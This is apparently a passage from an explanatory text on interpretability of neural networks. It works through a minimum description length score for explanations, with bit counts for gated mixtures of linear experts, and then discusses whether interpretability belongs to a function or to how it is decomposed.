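Many explanations may be accurate enough, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They adapt the minimum description length principle, which selects the hypothesis that allows someone to communicate the data in the fewest bits, counting both the hypothesis and the corrections it needs. Here the model's behaviour takes the place of the data, and the explanation takes the place of the hypothesis. The length of an explanation built from parts is

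L = L(D) + Σ L(f) + L_int.

L(D) is the description length of the wiring, and the sum adds the description length of each component f. The last term, L_int, is the length of the description that relates the components to ideas people already have. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation.

In a worked example, they count 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 bits for each parameter, and leave out the last term. Their model classifies animals and colours from 64 input features. As a single box, it takes 2,096 bits. A version with separate parts for animals and colours, in which the colour part still reads some of the animal part's internal values, takes 1,824. Removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744.

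The same scores show what a gate adds to the earlier mixture of five linear experts with eight features each. The experts can be combined by a fixed average, a linear gate or a neural gate with 64 hidden units.

| Model and how it is drawn | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average, merged into one formula | 3 | 9 | 120 |
| Fixed average, experts drawn separately | 17 | 50 | 672 |
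| Linear gate | 20 | 81 | 968 |
| Neural gate, drawn as one box | 20 | 946 | 7,888 |
| Neural gate, every unit drawn | 475 | 946 | 15,168 |

With the linear gate, the wiring takes 20 × 16 = 320 bits to describe and the parameters take 81 × 8 = 648. The five experts' 45 parameters take 360 bits with either gate. That is more than a third of the description when the gate is linear but less than 5% when it is neural, so reading all the experts in the neural-gated model covers very little of it.

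The last two rows describe the same function. Drawing every unit of the gate makes each part simple, since a hidden unit has only nine parameters, but the total description length nearly doubles because the drawing now has hundreds of connections. This is the transistor problem on a small scale. Dividing something into simpler parts shortens its description only if the parts save more bits than the extra connections add. Drawing the units can still be worthwhile, but only if it makes the gate easier to relate to human ideas by more than the 7,280 bits it adds.

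Nobody knows how to measure that last term, because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people are likely to understand, such as sparse ones. They prove that if the code ranks models in the same order as people would, shortening the description always improves the explanation. The proof is sound, but most of the difficulty remains, because finding such a code requires knowing what people find easy to interpret.

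Short descriptions can also be misleading. Reversing the gate in the two-line mixture changes the sign of its slope at x = 5 but not the number of bits needed to describe it. The pair of linear classifiers that tests for an exact total also has a short description, but questions about all its inputs can be intractable. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a human. They point to newer measures for readers with limited computing power as a possible remedy.

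### Does interpretability belong to the function?

The first two rows of the table are evidence that interpretability depends on how a learned function is written. Both rows describe the same function, but a reader can see a feature's effect immediately in the merged formula and has to calculate it from the five separate ones. A difference between two relu terms that always equals x is an even simpler example. The argument for attributing interpretability to the function itself is that people ultimately want to know what a model will do, and two models with the same outputs do the same things.

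But no choice of representation removes every difficulty. The two-line mixture decreases over part of its range however it is written, so an accurate description has to include the decrease. The representation determines how much work a reader must do to reach an accurate description, but the function limits how simple that description can be. Gauderis and colleagues take a similar view, holding a model's behaviour fixed and looking for a better way to divide it into parts.

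They don't assume that the best division follows the model's original layers or neurons, but dividing the model differently has a drawback. An attribution graph, for instance, only has to reproduce the whole model's output, so its parts needn't correspond to anything in the original. A researcher who wants to change the original model then has to find out where to intervene.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is a best way to divide a network into parts. They draw on philosophical work about mechanistic explanation, which accounts for a phenomenon through the organised activities of its parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the real one. A neuron's firing can be a simple event in an account of a brain circuit and a complicated process in an account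 of ion channels. They argue that researchers should likewise judge a decomposition of a network by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, which depends on their goals.

When researchers train a larger dictionary of features, a single feature often splits into several narrower ones, and there is no principled way to decide which version is correct. This is a serious problem if a network has only one true set of features. Otherwise, the broad feature may suit one task and the narrow ones another, just as a map of a country and a map of a city can both be accurate.

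This kind of pluralism has a limit, because two useful decompositions can predict different outputs after the same change to the model, and then at least one of them is wrong about that change. Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, which is a problem if the circuits predict different outputs after a change that someone intends to make.

In an ordinary mixture, too, the choice of parts depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether raising x raises the output of the two-line mixture may do best to ignore both experts and the gate. The output rises to about 11.8 at x = 2.94, falls to about 8.2 at x = 7.06, and then rises again. These three stretches answer the question directly, though none of them is a component of the model.
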